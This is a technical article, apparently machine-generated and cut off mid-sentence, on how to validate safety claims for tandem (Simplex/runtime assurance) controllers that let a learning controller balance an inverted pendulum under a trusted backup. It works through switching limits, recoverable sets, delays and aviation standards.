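# Validating safe learning controllers on unstable plants: what evidence can show that a tandem controller does not fail

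## The tandem controller and the 50 pendulum runs

A tandem controller pairs a program that learns to run a machine with a second, trusted program that can take over. The learning program may issue any command, including ones that would wreck the machine, and a switch transfers control to the trusted program before that happens. The arrangement is of most interest for machines that cannot simply be turned off when an experiment goes badly, such as an aircraft in flight. Anyone who builds or certifies such a system needs evidence that the trusted program always recovers the machine in time.

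Control engineers call the machine or process under control the plant. An unstable plant moves away from its operating point unless a controller keeps acting on it. The standard laboratory example is the inverted pendulum, a rod hinged to a cart, which a motor drives back and forth along a rail to keep the rod upright. Sazonov, Del Gobbo and colleagues (2002), in *Failure-Free Genetic Algorithm Optimization of a System Controller*, tested a tandem controller on a simulated pendulum at West Virginia University and reported no failure in 50 runs. The study is small enough to follow in detail, and it raises most of the questions that come up with larger systems.

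### Why trial and error is dangerous on an unstable plant

A controller that learns by trial and error will make errors. On a stable plant, many of these errors do little harm. A badly tuned heating controller, for example, makes the room too warm, and someone turns it off. Switching off the controller of an unstable plant does not make the plant safe. *Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 2003), the printed version of a 1989 lecture, lists three basic facts about such plants. They are harder to control than stable ones, by an amount that engineers can calculate. They cannot operate without their controller. Even with the controller running, they are stable only locally, so a large enough disturbance will still drive them out of control. Stein's examples include the Gripen fighter prototype that crashed on landing in 1989.

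The speed of the divergence follows from simple mechanics. If all the mass of a rod of length $L$ sits at its tip, a small lean grows in proportion to $e^{pt}$, with $p=\sqrt{g/L}$ and $g$ the acceleration of gravity. For a rod of one metre $p$ is about 3.1 per second, so the lean doubles roughly every 0.22 seconds. For a rod of 25 centimetres it doubles every 0.11 seconds, and a lean that nobody corrects for a full second grows more than five-hundredfold by this formula. (The rod hits the cart long before that.)

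Stein also quantifies the controller's small margin for error. The sensitivity of a feedback loop is the factor by which the loop magnifies or damps a disturbance at a given frequency. Bode's integral, which holds for every stabilising controller of finite bandwidth, fixes the total of the logarithm of sensitivity over all frequencies at zero for a stable loop and at $\pi p$ for a loop with one unstable mode of rate $p$. If the loop can act only up to a frequency $\Omega$, the lowest sensitivity it can hold across that whole range is about $e^{\pi p/\Omega}$. Stein assumes that a person balancing a stick has a useful range of about 2 hertz, and finds that this minimum rises steeply once the stick is shorter than a foot and a half. At such high sensitivities, even minor imperfections in the controller make the loop unstable, and a learning algorithm that starts from random settings has much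 larger ones.

The motor sets a harder limit. Suppose the cart can accelerate at $a$, up to some maximum $a_{max}$. For small leans $\theta$ of the same idealised rod, $\ddot\theta=(g\theta-a)/L$, and the quantity $z=\theta+\dot\theta/p$, which combines the lean with the speed of falling, obeys

$$\dot z=p\left(z-\frac{a}{g}\right).$$

Once $z$ exceeds $a_{max}/g$, it grows whatever the controller commands. A cart that can accelerate at no more than 2 m/s² cannot recover a motionless rod that leans more than about 12 degrees, and the limit is smaller if the rod is already falling outwards. The rail's limited length reduces the recoverable range further, because the cart needs room to get back under the rod.

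### The parts of a tandem controller

The safe controller need not perform well, but engineers must have good reason to trust it to keep the plant stable. The learning controller is the one in training, and nobody assumes anything about its output. The switch decides which of the two acts on the plant by comparing the measured state with a set of switching limits. When the state crosses a limit, the switch transfers control to the safe controller. This transfer, called a hand-over, is a normal event. A failure is a physical event that must not happen, which for the pendulum is that the rod drops or the cart reaches the end of the rail.

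The tandem controller's safety also depends on the recoverable set, which contains all states from which the safe controller can bring the plant back without a failure. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives a stricter formal definition, which requires that each state in the set satisfy every safety constraint and that the safe controller, starting from that state, keep all later states in the set. The set therefore depends on which safe controller is used. It is usually smaller than the region from which the best possible controller could save the plant, and a more cautious or sluggish safe controller may shrink it considerably.

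If every hand-over happens inside the recoverable set, and the switch and the safe controller work, then the plant does not fail, however bad the learning controller is. The design is attractive because the safety argument does not require analysing the learning controller, which changes all the time and may be a neural network that nobody can analyse. The argument depends instead on the limits, which must lie inside the recoverable set with a margin, because the switch reads the state only at intervals and the plant keeps moving in between. Limits that are too wide lead to late hand-overs, while limits that are too narrow may leave the learning controller too little room to learn anything useful.

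The outer boundary for the idealised rod above took one line of algebra, but it is much harder to find for larger plants with limited actuators. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) calls constructing the sets that such boundaries enclose perhaps the most fundamental challenge in this kind of control. The general method requires solving a partial differential equation over the whole state space, and the computation grows so fast with the number of state variables that it is impractical for an aircraft. Designers therefore use approximations, and the pendulum study used a very simple one.

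### The West Virginia University study

Sazonov and colleagues wanted to use a genetic algorithm to improve a controller. The algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, or specimens, scores each of them, and breeds the next generation by recombining the better ones and changing them at random. It needs only a score for each trial, not a mathematical model of the plant, so in principle it can tune a controller on the real machine with all its friction and slack. But it keeps producing bad specimens. Sazonov and colleagues acknowledge that although the average quality of control rises over the generations, the population does not become safer, and the controller on trial at any moment may be unstable.

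Their plant was a numerical model of a cart and rod, with a direct-current motor and sensors for the cart position and rod angle. They chose a model over an actual pendulum to make the experiments quicker and simpler. The model is more realistic than a textbook exercise. Its motor has a dead zone, a range of small voltages to which it does not respond, and it saturates, so above a certain voltage the force stops increasing. Its sensors have offsets, noise and limited resolution.

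The safe controller is an LQG design, short for linear-quadratic-Gaussian. The designer describes the plant near its operating point by linear equations, chooses a cost that adds up squared deviations and squared control effort, and computes the feedback gains that minimise the expected cost when the noise is Gaussian. Because the sensors show only part of the state, a Kalman filter estimates the rest. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, describe a loop of this form, which at each sampling instant $k$ comes down to three steps:

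$$u_k=-K\hat x_k,\qquad r_k=y_k-C\hat x_k,\qquad \hat x_{k+1}=A\hat x_k+Bu_k+Lr_k.$$

Here $\hat x$ is the estimated state, $u$ the command, $y$ the sensor readings and $r$ the gap between those readings and the ones the estimate implies. $A$, $B$ and $C$ come from the linear model, $K$ turns the estimate into a command, and the gain $L$ (not a length here) uses $r$ to correct the next estimate. For the pendulum, $y$ has two entries and the state has four: position, angle and their two velocities. The linear equations leave out motor saturation and the ends of the rail, so in the linear model the LQG controller can recover from any state. The linear design alone therefore doesn't show where the recoverable set of the actual pendulum ends.

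The learning controller is a small neural network with four inputs (the same four state variables), hidden layers of four and two neurons, and one output, which the program scales to a motor control voltage between 0 and 5 volts. It has 33 weights, evidently 26 connections and 7 bias terms. The genetic algorithm stores each weight as a 32-bit number, with 24 bits for the integer part and 8 for the fraction, so a specimen is a string of 1,056 bits. Random strings of this kind decode to weights in the millions, which drive the network's neurons to one extreme or the other. Sazonov and colleagues report that the optimisation always ended in "bang-bang" controllers, which switch the motor between extremes with little in between, and the large weights may be part of the reason.

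Each trial begins with the safe controller, which has 5 seconds to move the cart to the middle of the rail and balance the rod. The procedure contains no check that the plant has actually settled by then. The program loads the next specimen's weights into the network, and the switch connects the network to the cart for up to $T$ seconds. At every sampling interval $\Delta T$ the switch compares the state with the limits. (The paper gives no value for either time.) If the state stays inside the limits throughout, the specimen receives the score

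$$F=\int_0^T q(t)\,dt,\qquad q(t)=\frac{P(t)^2}{P_W^2}+\frac{A(t)^2}{A_W^2},$$

where $P$ is the cart position, $A$ the rod angle, and $P_W$ and $A_W$ are weights that the designer chooses. A low score is a good one. If the state crosses a limit at time $M$, the safe controller takes over, the trial ends, and the score becomes

$$F=\int_0^M q(t)\,dt+(1.1\,T-M)\,q_{max},\qquad q_{max}=\frac{P_M^2}{P_W^2}+\frac{A_M^2}{A_W^2},$$

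with $P_M$ and $A_M$ the largest possible displacement and angle. (The printed formula multiplies only the position part of $q_{max}$ by the time factor, but the units require it on both parts.) A specimen that forces a hand-over thus scores as though it had spent the rest of its time, plus a tenth of $T$, in the worst possible state. Without the extra tenth, a hand-over in the final instant would cost nothing.

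After all 100 specimens have had their trial, the algorithm breeds a new generation with a crossover probability of 0.5 and a mutation probability of 0.1. It keeps the best 5% unchanged and restarts another 5% from random bits, so even the last generation contains about five controllers that have never undergone selection. After 500 generations, the same 100 specimens repeat their trials for 20 selection generations without breeding. The program adds up each specimen's scores and selects the one with the lowest total, so that one lucky trial does not determine the result.

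One optimisation therefore takes 52,000 trials, and on a real cart the 5-second resets alone would take 72 hours. In the selection stage, the program also returns the simulated pendulum to its initial state between trials, which is impossible with a real pendulum.

For the switching limits, Sazonov and colleagues drew a four-dimensional box around the upright, centred position.

| State variable | Range of the network's input | Switching limit |
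|---|---|---|
| Cart position | ±50 cm | ±10 cm |
| Cart velocity | ±500 cm/s | ±20 cm/s |
| Rod angle | ±28.6 degrees | ±5.7 degrees |
| Rod angular velocity | ±286 degrees/s | ±115 degrees/s |

The rule for choosing the box was sound. It required that, one sampling interval after any state on the box's boundary, the system still be in the region where the safe controller is stable. Sazonov and colleagues state that their box lay inside that region and left the genetic algorithm enough space to work, but they show no calculation or measurement of the region, so a reader cannot tell whether these four numbers satisfied the rule.

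The learned controllers balanced better than the safe one. Over 30 seconds of balancing, the safe controller had a root-mean-square error of 1.39 cm in cart position and 0.71 degrees in rod angle. Sazonov and colleagues put the average improvement at about 49% for the cart and 21% for the rod, although the five settings of the weights $P_W$ and $A_W$ in their results table average 48% for the cart. Weights that emphasized the cart cut its error by 53% and the rod's by only 10%, while weights that emphasized the rod cut the cart's error by 39% and the rod's by 33%. The best single specimen cut the cart error by 59% and the rod error by 22%.

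The paper's only statement on safety is that the pendulum "did not fail (reach the end of the rail or drop the rod)" in 50 test runs. It does not define a test run. If each was a complete optimisation at the usual settings, the 50 runs contain 2.6 million trials, many of them with controllers that were little better than random. If each was a single period of balancing, the runs provide very little evidence of safety. The paper also does not report the number of hand-overs or how far outside the box the state was when they occurred, although these are the only moments that test the safe controller. Even if each run was a complete optimisation, 50 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about one run in twenty.

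Sazonov and colleagues call the switch probably the most important part of the method. They close by asking for further research on how to set it so that the safe controller is guaranteed to recover from any dangerous situation while the learning controller keeps as much space as possible. They promise that guaranteed recovery in their title, with the word "failure-free". They suggest replacing the box with a predictor that maps the safe controller's stability region while that controller runs alone.

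They also point out that the learning controller learns only inside the limits. The box within those limits is less than a thousandth of the volume of the network's input range, and a network that works well inside the box may do anything outside it. So either the limits should cover every state the finished controller will meet in service, or the switch and the safe controller have to stay in place after learning ends.

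The last gap is that all the evidence comes from a simulation. Sazonov and colleagues conclude that the method can operate directly on the controlled system without jeopardising its safety, which is a claim about hardware. They had verified the model's accuracy earlier, while designing a classical controller for it. But the bang-bang networks drive the cart and rod faster than the safe controller does, so that check may not cover the conditions in which most of the hand-overs took place.

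### Simplex and runtime assurance

The pendulum study cites no earlier work on trusted and untrusted controllers in tandem, but Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) had already described such a design in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*. They called it the Simplex architecture and had developed it at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. They were concerned that factories and armed forces kept outdated control programs because one faulty update could stop a production line or worse. Simplex let a new program run the plant under observation, with a separate safety controller for plants that do not fail safely on their own. In one demonstration, a personal computer controlled an inverted pendulum. They invited the audience to rewrite the control program while it ran and to add any bugs they liked, and reported that the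 changes could improve the control but not degrade it.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, describes the principle as using simplicity to control complexity, and gives the Boeing 777 as an example. The aircraft has a sophisticated normal flight controller and a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747. According to Sha, the aircraft should stay within the secondary controller's stability envelope while the normal controller flies it. Runtime assurance is the broader term for monitoring an untrusted component in operation and replacing its output when safety is at risk. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) treats Simplex as one runtime assurance design and gives as an example the automatic ground collision avoidance of fighter aircraft, where the safety controller is a fixed roll-and-pull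 manoeuvre.

Neural networks have revived the idea because, as Shen and Wang (2025) argue in *Emergency-Brake Simplex*, nobody can fully debug modern AI controllers, which is what engineers used to say of large programs. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies Simplex to neural controllers on a physical rotary pendulum. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, use it for mobile robots, with a controller that learned by imitation and deliberately injected faults. The largest plant among the recent examples is a modified F-16, on which Singletary and colleagues tested a runtime assurance system over five flights in September 2024. A human pilot acted as the untrusted controller and tried on purpose to break the limits. The system avoids an abrupt hand-over by blending the pilot's commands with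 those of a backup manoeuvre, whose share rises smoothly towards 100% as the aircraft nears the edge of its safe region.

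## Turning "never fails" into a claim that can be tested

The phrase "failure-free" in the pendulum paper's title could mean that nobody saw a failure, that failures are very rare, or that they cannot happen. All three are legitimate claims to make about a tandem controller, but they need different evidence, and a test campaign that supports one may provide almost no support for another.

### Three claims in one phrase

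An observation such as "the rod did not drop in 50 runs" describes past runs. Supporting it requires a definition of failure, a record of every run, and instruments that would have detected a failure. If these requirements are met, no later event can refute the observation, but it does not guarantee the outcome of the 51st run.

A statistical claim predicts that the probability of failure per run, under stated conditions, is below some value $p$, with a confidence of, say, 95%. It rests on the same record as the observation, but depends much more on how the engineers collected that record. The runs have to be a fair sample of the conditions the machine will meet, and one run must not influence the next. The system has to stay the same throughout, or change as it will in service. The engineers also have to fix the number of runs and the definition of failure in advance. If they exclude a crash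 afterwards because a sensor had come loose, the stated confidence no longer applies.

A conditional guarantee is a stronger but narrower claim that no failure is possible, whatever the learning controller does, if the listed assumptions hold. It rests on a proof or an exhaustive computation. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) gives a precise version for a plant model with a finite number of states, a known initial state and fixed rules for moving between states. A switching policy is safe if the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is zero. This means "never" over unlimited time, but only in the model.

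A safety guarantee can depend mostly on its assumptions. Miller and colleagues list the Black-box Simplex method as safe only if the safe controller can keep the plant safe from every safe state. An unstable plant with a weak motor does not meet this condition, because a rod that has not yet fallen can already be leaning too far for the motor to recover it.

Guarantees and statistics can work together. If a correct proof rules out failure whenever all its assumptions hold, then

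$$P(\text{failure})\le P(\text{at least one assumption breaks}).$$

Testers then estimate how often the machine's surroundings or components violate the assumptions, for example how often a gust exceeds the assumed maximum, rather than how often the machine fails. This can be easier because weather services have decades of gust measurements, and a new controller has no comparable flight record.

### Why "never" needs conditions

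A motor's force is limited, so no controller can recover from every disturbance. The idealised rod of the previous section cannot be recovered once $z=\theta+\dot\theta/p$ exceeds $a_{max}/g$, where $p$ is now the growth rate of a lean and $a_{max}$ is the cart's greatest acceleration. A sudden knock that adds an angular velocity $\Delta$ immediately raises $z$ by $\Delta/p$. So even if the rod is upright and at rest, a knock of more than $p\,a_{max}/g$ puts it beyond recovery. For a one-metre rod on a cart that can accelerate at up to 2 m/s², this limit is about 37 degrees per second.

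Engineers often model disturbances as Gaussian variables, which have no upper bound. The LQG method behind the pendulum's safe controller uses this model. If the rod receives one Gaussian knock every second, with a standard deviation of a fifth of the fatal size, a fatal knock arrives about once every 20 days. This is true even if the controller always brings the rod back to rest before the next knock, which no real controller could do.

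A controller with any constant risk of failure will almost certainly fail if it runs long enough. With a constant failure rate $\lambda$, the probability of at least one failure within a time $t$ is $1-e^{-\lambda t}$. A rate of 1 in 10,000 per hour gives a 63% chance of failure over 10,000 hours, or about 14 months of continuous operation. Keeping the chance below 1% over the same period requires a rate of about one in a million per hour. A claim about failure therefore means very little without a duration, unless the rate is exactly zero.

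A designer can get "never" back by assuming a limit on the disturbances, and the price is a smaller recoverable set. If outside pushes add at most $w_{max}$ to the rod's angular acceleration, then in the worst case

$$\dot z=p\left(z-\frac{a_{max}}{g}\right)+\frac{w_{max}}{p},$$

and the cart can bring $z$ back only from values below $a_{max}/g-w_{max}/p^2$. For the same one-metre rod, a sideways force on the tip of about a tenth of the rod's weight cuts the largest recoverable lean from about 12 degrees to about 6, leaving aside the ends of the rail. The guarantee then covers that force and no larger one, and it still presumes a working motor and an uninterrupted power supply.

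### What the claim has to specify

*Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), defines safety as keeping risks within stated limits during both learning and operation. For a tandem controller, those limits require more than one number.

The first step is to define failure as an event that two observers would agree on. "The rod drops" seems clear enough on a laboratory bench. In a simulation, someone has to define the drop as an angle, and the pendulum paper doesn't give one.

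The operating conditions include the disturbances, sensor faults, starting states and task. Sazonov and colleagues describe no outside pushes or failed sensors, and the only task was to balance the rod near the middle of the rail. So their result does not extend to a cart that has to follow a moving target, or to one with a broken angle sensor.

The unit of exposure can be a run, a hand-over or an hour, and the choice changes what the number means. Suppose a fraction $q$ of hand-overs ends in failure, the learning controller forces $h$ hand-overs per hour, and everything else contributes a rate $r$. Then the failure rate per hour is roughly

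$$\lambda\approx hq+r.$$

If $q$ is 1 in 100,000 and there are ten hand-overs an hour, the hand-overs alone produce the rate of 1 in 10,000 per hour from the example above. If the learning controller improves until it forces only one hand-over an hour, their contribution to the hourly rate falls tenfold, although each hand-over is as dangerous as before. An hourly figure therefore mixes the quality of the safety equipment with the current skill of the learner, and a figure per hand-over separates them better. A figure per run can obscure even more, because a run can include many hand-overs. One optimisation in the pendulum study contains 52,000 trials, and each can force a hand-over, so a failure probability of one in a million per hand-over could add up to about 5% per optimisation.

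The claim should also state how much of the time the learning controller was in control. A tandem controller can pass a safety test because of the safe controller alone if the switching limits are so narrow that the learning controller hardly ever acts. Miller and colleagues address this by treating safety as a hard requirement and maximising the use of the untrusted controller.

Finally, the claim has to list which parts may change. In the pendulum study, only the network's weights change. A guarantee that covers every possible output of the learning controller still holds after any change of weights, but a statistical claim may not, because another learning algorithm may cross the limits at other places or at higher speed. The formula $1-e^{-\lambda t}$ also assumes a constant rate, which is doubtful for a controller that changes from hour to hour.

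### Three routes to a failure

A late switch is the most obvious way for a tandem controller to fail. The learning controller drives the plant out of the recoverable set before the safe controller takes over, because the switch checks too seldom, reads a wrong value or does not act. A switch that works as designed can also be late if the designer chose the wrong test. One natural design simulates the untrusted controller a short time ahead and switches only if the simulation ends in an unsafe state. Miller and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee safety, since inertia and delays may already have made recovery impossible when the safe controller takes over. For example, the 2 m/s² cart cannot recover the one-metre rod from a motionless lean of 20 degrees. Yet a simulation that looks 0.2 seconds ahead with the motor idle shows the rod at about 24 degrees, still far from dropped,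 so the switch leaves the learning controller in charge.

In a failed recovery, the switch acts on time but the safe controller still loses control of the plant. This may happen because the switching limits include states outside the recoverable set, because the safe controller has a fault, or because it starts from a poor estimate of the state.

The plant can also fail while the safe controller is in routine control, long after any hand-over. A strong gust, a worn part or a flaw in the safe controller's design is enough to cause this. In the pendulum study, the safe controller is in routine control during the resets between trials.

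These routes cover every failure as long as exactly one controller is connected to the plant at any moment. If the learning controller is in charge when the rod drops, the switch was late by definition. This includes a knock so violent that it throws the rod from inside the limits to a hopeless state within one sampling interval. Faster software would not have helped there, and the designer has to narrow either the limits or the claimed range of disturbances. The total risk is at most the sum of the three,

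$$P(\text{failure})\le P(\text{late switch})+P(\text{failed recovery})+P(\text{failure in ordinary charge}),$$

and a test may cover them very unevenly. A thousand hours of quiet balancing by the safe controller provide no evidence about recovery if no hand-over took place.

None of the three terms requires the learning controller to perform well, so validation has to focus on the switch and the safe controller. This usually makes the task easier, because both are small and fixed, and ordinary engineering methods can deal with them. The learning controller still affects the evidence in one way, by determining how fast the plant is moving when it crosses a limit. Hand-overs from a gentle learning controller may make recovery look easier than it will be with a bang-bang network.

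### How ASTM F3269 assigns the burden of proof

The aviation industry's standard for runtime assurance divides the work in the same way. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (ASTM F3269-21, 2021) is meant mainly for drones with functions that were not developed under the accepted aerospace rules. It lists machine learning and genetic algorithms as examples, so the pendulum's learning controller would qualify. ASTM, a standards organisation, issued the first edition in 2017 and approved the current one, which its catalogue lists as active, in July 2021.

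The standard requires every part except the learning controller to be "assured", meaning there is sufficient evidence that the part meets an acceptable level of rigour.

| Part of the tandem controller | Name in F3269 | What the designer has to ensure |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor processing | Input Manager | It checks all data for consistency and reports their accuracy and delay |
| Switch | Safety Monitor and RTA Switch | It detects behaviour that will lead out of the safe state, and exactly one controller is connected at all times |
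| Safe controller | Recovery Function | Its output is ready at the moment of selection and keeps the system within its bounds |
| Learning controller | Complex Function | No assurance evidence, though ASTM warns against using the method to excuse poor design |

Several ASTM requirements address the routes to failure. The designer must quantify every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, to guard against a late switch. The designer must also guard against a failed recovery by computing the system's coverage, which is the set of operating points where a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function can keep the system safe. The system may operate only within its coverage, so the coverage sets the operating conditions for any safety claim. ASTM counts the recovery as lasting until the state is back inside the switching limits, where that is possible. A tester can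 use this definition to distinguish a failed recovery from a failure during ordinary control.

Under the standard, the designer sets bounds that keep the system safe, with the switching limits inside them. The runtime assurance system has failed as soon as it leaves those bounds, even if nothing breaks. For the pendulum, such a bound might be a lean of 10 degrees. This definition makes failures easier to count, and tests can reveal a problem before the rod drops.

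In *ASTM F3269* (2021), Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, including a specialist from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explain the draft of the standard's current edition. They write that the trusted parts need the same assurance level as the function the untrusted part performs. If that function requires level A, the most demanding in aviation, then so do the monitor, the switch and the recovery function. The recovery function may perform worse than the controller it replaces, but it must work safely wherever that controller operates. In return, a manufacturer can upgrade the untrusted function after certification with fewer changes to the approval. The standard's requirements do not specify how much evidence is enough. They contain no failure probability and leave the level of rigour to the safety assessment of the whole aircraft.

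Regulators have been more cautious. In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, signed in July 2024, the FAA lists runtime assurance as a research topic and asks whether the model that evaluates the system's behaviour was designed correctly, how confident one can be that the backup guarantees safe performance, and why, if it does, the backup isn't the primary system. The pendulum study offers an answer to the last question, since its learned controllers balanced better than the safe one, but it offers much less on the first two.

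The FAA also separates AI that is fixed before use from AI that keeps learning in operation. It gives the second kind lower priority and expected its safety assurance to remain at the discovery stage for more than three years. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025 and planned a second for 2026, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA describes its framework as initially preventing "adaptive or continuous learning in safety-related AI systems". On these terms, a tandem controller might help train a network that is frozen before service, but a tandem controller that keeps learning in flight has no clear path to approval. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety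 Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project that assessed runtime assurance among other methods, still recommends developing new AI-specific standards and certification processes.

### The pendulum claim in testable form

The results from Sazonov and colleagues describe only 50 simulated runs. A statistical version of "never fails" would read as follows, with numbers chosen for the symbols before the first run.

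> At 95% confidence, the probability that one complete optimisation on the simulated pendulum contains a failure is below $p$. The simulation uses the published motor and sensor model, with no outside pushes and no sensor failures. A complete optimisation starts from new random weights and runs 52,000 trials of up to $T$ seconds each. A failure is a rod angle above $\theta_{max}$ or a cart at the end of the rail at any time, including during the resets. The genetic algorithm may change the network's 33 weights, and everything else stays fixed.

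The 50 runs support a $p$ of about one in twenty at best. A second figure should give the failure probability per hand-over, with the number of hand-overs and the cart and rod speeds at each.

The paper's title needs the conditional version, which concerns the switching box and covers every possible learning controller:

> Suppose sensor errors stay below $e$, outside pushes stay below $w$, and the safe controller's command reaches the motor within a time $\delta$ of the reading that triggers the switch. Then the LQG controller recovers the pendulum after any sequence of voltages between 0 and 5 volts, applied from any state inside the box for one sampling interval plus $\delta$.

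Even fifty thousand runs without a failure cannot prove this statement, but a single starting state and voltage sequence that make the rod fall would disprove it. A computer can search for such a case.

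## Setting switching limits that leave time to recover

Before a computer searches for a case that makes the rod fall, a short calculation can show roughly how large the box of switching limits can be. Because the motor's force is limited, some boxes contain states from which no safe controller could recover.

### The recoverable set on an endless rail

A real rod has its mass spread along its length, but for small leans it falls like an idealised rod with all its mass at the tip. Yoshida and Matsumoto (2009), in *Stabilizing Control for an Inverted Pendulum with Restricted Travel*, give the length of the equivalent rod as

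$$L=\frac{mL_G^2+J_G}{mL_G},$$

where $m$ is the mass, $L_G$ the distance from the hinge to the centre of gravity and $J_G$ the moment of inertia about that centre. For a uniform rod, $L$ is two-thirds of the actual length. With this $L$ and a frictionless hinge, the earlier equations for the idealised rod still hold.

The growth rate of a lean, earlier written $p$, is $\lambda=\sqrt{g/L}$ from here on. (It has nothing to do with the failure rate $\lambda$ of the previous section.) The combination $z=\theta+\dot\theta/\lambda$ still obeys $\dot z=\lambda(z-a/g)$, and a second combination develops independently of it:

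$$s=\theta-\frac{\dot\theta}{\lambda},\quad \dot s=-\lambda\left(s-\frac{a}{g}\right).$$

The lean is the average of $z$ and $s$. With the motor idle, $s$ dies away and $z$ grows, so only $z$ can put the rod beyond recovery. Write $A=a_{max}/g$ for the cart's greatest acceleration as a fraction of gravity. As before, the rod is lost once $|z|$ exceeds $A$. If $|z|$ is smaller, a full push brings it to zero within a time $\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{A}{A-|z|}$, after which the controller only has to hold it there while $s$ fades. On an endless rail, the recoverable set of the best possible controller is therefore

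$$\left|\theta+\frac{\dot\theta}{\lambda}\right|<\frac{a_{max}}{g}.$$

This is a diagonal strip on a plot of angular velocity against angle. A rod leaning 5 degrees can be outside the strip if it is falling outwards, but is inside if it is swinging back.

An actual safe controller may recover only part of the strip. Yoshida and Matsumoto prove for a closely related system that a controller recovers every recoverable state if it responds only to the unstable combination and pushes as hard as allowed when necessary. The LQG controller in the pendulum study also responds to the cart's position. To bring the cart back to the middle, it must first push the cart outwards so that the rod leans inwards, which can use up motor force needed to balance the rod.

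The strip also assumes a motor whose force does not depend on speed. Wan (1965), in *Control of a Simple Case of Inherently Unstable Systems*, built a pendulum on a 6 kg cart whose motor pushed with 13.6 newtons at standstill, enough for about 2.3 m/s². The push weakened as the cart sped up, which added a third term to the unstable combination:

$$z=\theta+0.241\,\dot\theta+0.138\,\dot r,$$

with $r$ the cart position in metres and angles in radians. Wan's figures put the largest recoverable $|z|$ at about 0.16, or 9 degrees, where a constant force would allow 13. If the cart is already moving at 0.9 m/s in the direction of the lean, the third term alone takes up three-quarters of this allowance. The linear model in the pendulum study has a friction term of the same kind, so the strip probably flatters that cart too.

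### The corner of the pendulum study's box

Sazonov and colleagues report neither the rod length nor the motor force, so any check of their box has to assume one of them. Assuming $L=0.5$ m, which corresponds to a uniform 75 cm rod, gives $\lambda\approx4.4$ per second.

The angle limit of 5.7 degrees is 0.1 radians. A motionless rod at this limit needs a cart that can accelerate at about 1 m/s². The angular velocity limit of 115 degrees per second is 2 radians per second, and an upright rod moving at this speed needs 4.4 m/s². If both variables are at their limits and the rod is falling outwards, then

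$$z=0.1+\frac{2}{4.43}\approx0.55,$$

and the cart needs about 5.4 m/s². (The full nonlinear equation gives 5.7, so the linear estimate is slightly optimistic.)

Suppose the motor can accelerate the cart at up to 5 m/s². The cart can then recover the rod from either limit when the other variables are zero, but not from the corner of the box, where both variables are at their limits. Testing each limit separately would miss this failure. The two effects add up in $z$, but a box limits each variable independently of the others. Limiting $z$ itself avoids the problem and adds only one multiplication and one addition to the switch's computation.

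The learning controller may never reach that corner, though. Each trial starts with the cart and rod nearly at rest, and a push that sets the rod falling one way also drives the cart the other way, where it soon breaks its limit of 20 cm/s. The motor cannot directly change the sum $\dot r+L\dot\theta$, which only gravity alters, at the rate $g\theta$. It follows that before any limit trips, $z$ can reach at most

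$$2\left(\theta_{lim}+\frac{v_{lim}}{\lambda L}\right)\approx0.38,$$

where $\theta_{lim}$ and $v_{lim}$ are the limits on angle and cart velocity. Recovery from there needs at most 3.7 m/s², and with this rod the angular velocity limit never comes into play. Sazonov and colleagues required their rule to hold at every point on the box's boundary, which takes a cart capable of at least 5.4 m/s². A weaker cart could still have passed all 50 runs, because no run described in the paper includes an outside knock that could throw the rod into the corner.

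### What a delay costs

Some time passes between the moment the state crosses a limit and the moment the safe controller's force acts on the cart. The crossing may happen just after the switch has read the sensors, which wastes almost a full sampling interval. The computer then needs time to calculate, and the motor needs time to build up force. During this delay $\tau$ the learning controller may be pushing the wrong way at full force, so that $\dot z=\lambda(z+A)$ and

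$$z(\tau)=(z_0+A)\,e^{\lambda\tau}-A.$$

The safe controller can only recover the rod if $z(\tau)$ is still below $A$. The largest safe threshold is therefore

$$z_0<\frac{a_{max}}{g}\left(2e^{-\lambda\tau}-1\right).$$

For the 0.5-metre rod, this gives:

| Delay | Threshold left | Acceleration needed to recover from the box's corner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 100% | 5.4 m/s² |
| 20 ms | 83% | 6.5 m/s² |
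| 50 ms | 60% | 9.0 m/s² |
| 100 ms | 28% | 19 m/s² |
| 156 ms | 0% | none is enough |

No switching limits are safe if the delay exceeds $\ln 2/\lambda$, the time in which a small lean doubles. This holds however strong the motor is, because a stronger motor also lets the learning controller do more damage before the hand-over. If the motor stood idle during a 100 ms delay, 64% of the threshold would remain. A designer who cannot shorten the delay could therefore still gain room by restricting how hard the learning controller may push. The designer has to measure the delay on the real machine, because a simulated switch may act instantly.

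Shin and Kim (1992), in *Derivation and Application of Hard Deadlines for Real-Time Control Systems*, approach the problem from the other side. Their "hard deadline" is the longest delay that the plant can tolerate from its present state. They find it by simulating longer and longer delays until the plant leaves its allowed states or can no longer meet its final requirements. For the pendulum under a full wrong push, the formula above gives the deadline directly:

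$$\tau_{max}=\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{2A}{A+|z|}.$$

The deadline is 65 ms when $z$ is at half its limit and 12 ms when $z$ is at 90% of it. Shin and Kim also show that a stale command can do harm even when nobody intends it. In one of their examples, the plant drifts by only 5% per sampling period, but a feedback law that normally stabilises it makes it unstable if the command changes only every fourth period, because each correction lasts too long.

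Outside pushes that add at most $w$ to the angular acceleration take off the same $w/\lambda^2$ as in the previous section. If the switch's reading of $z$ is also wrong by at most $e$, the switch has to act at

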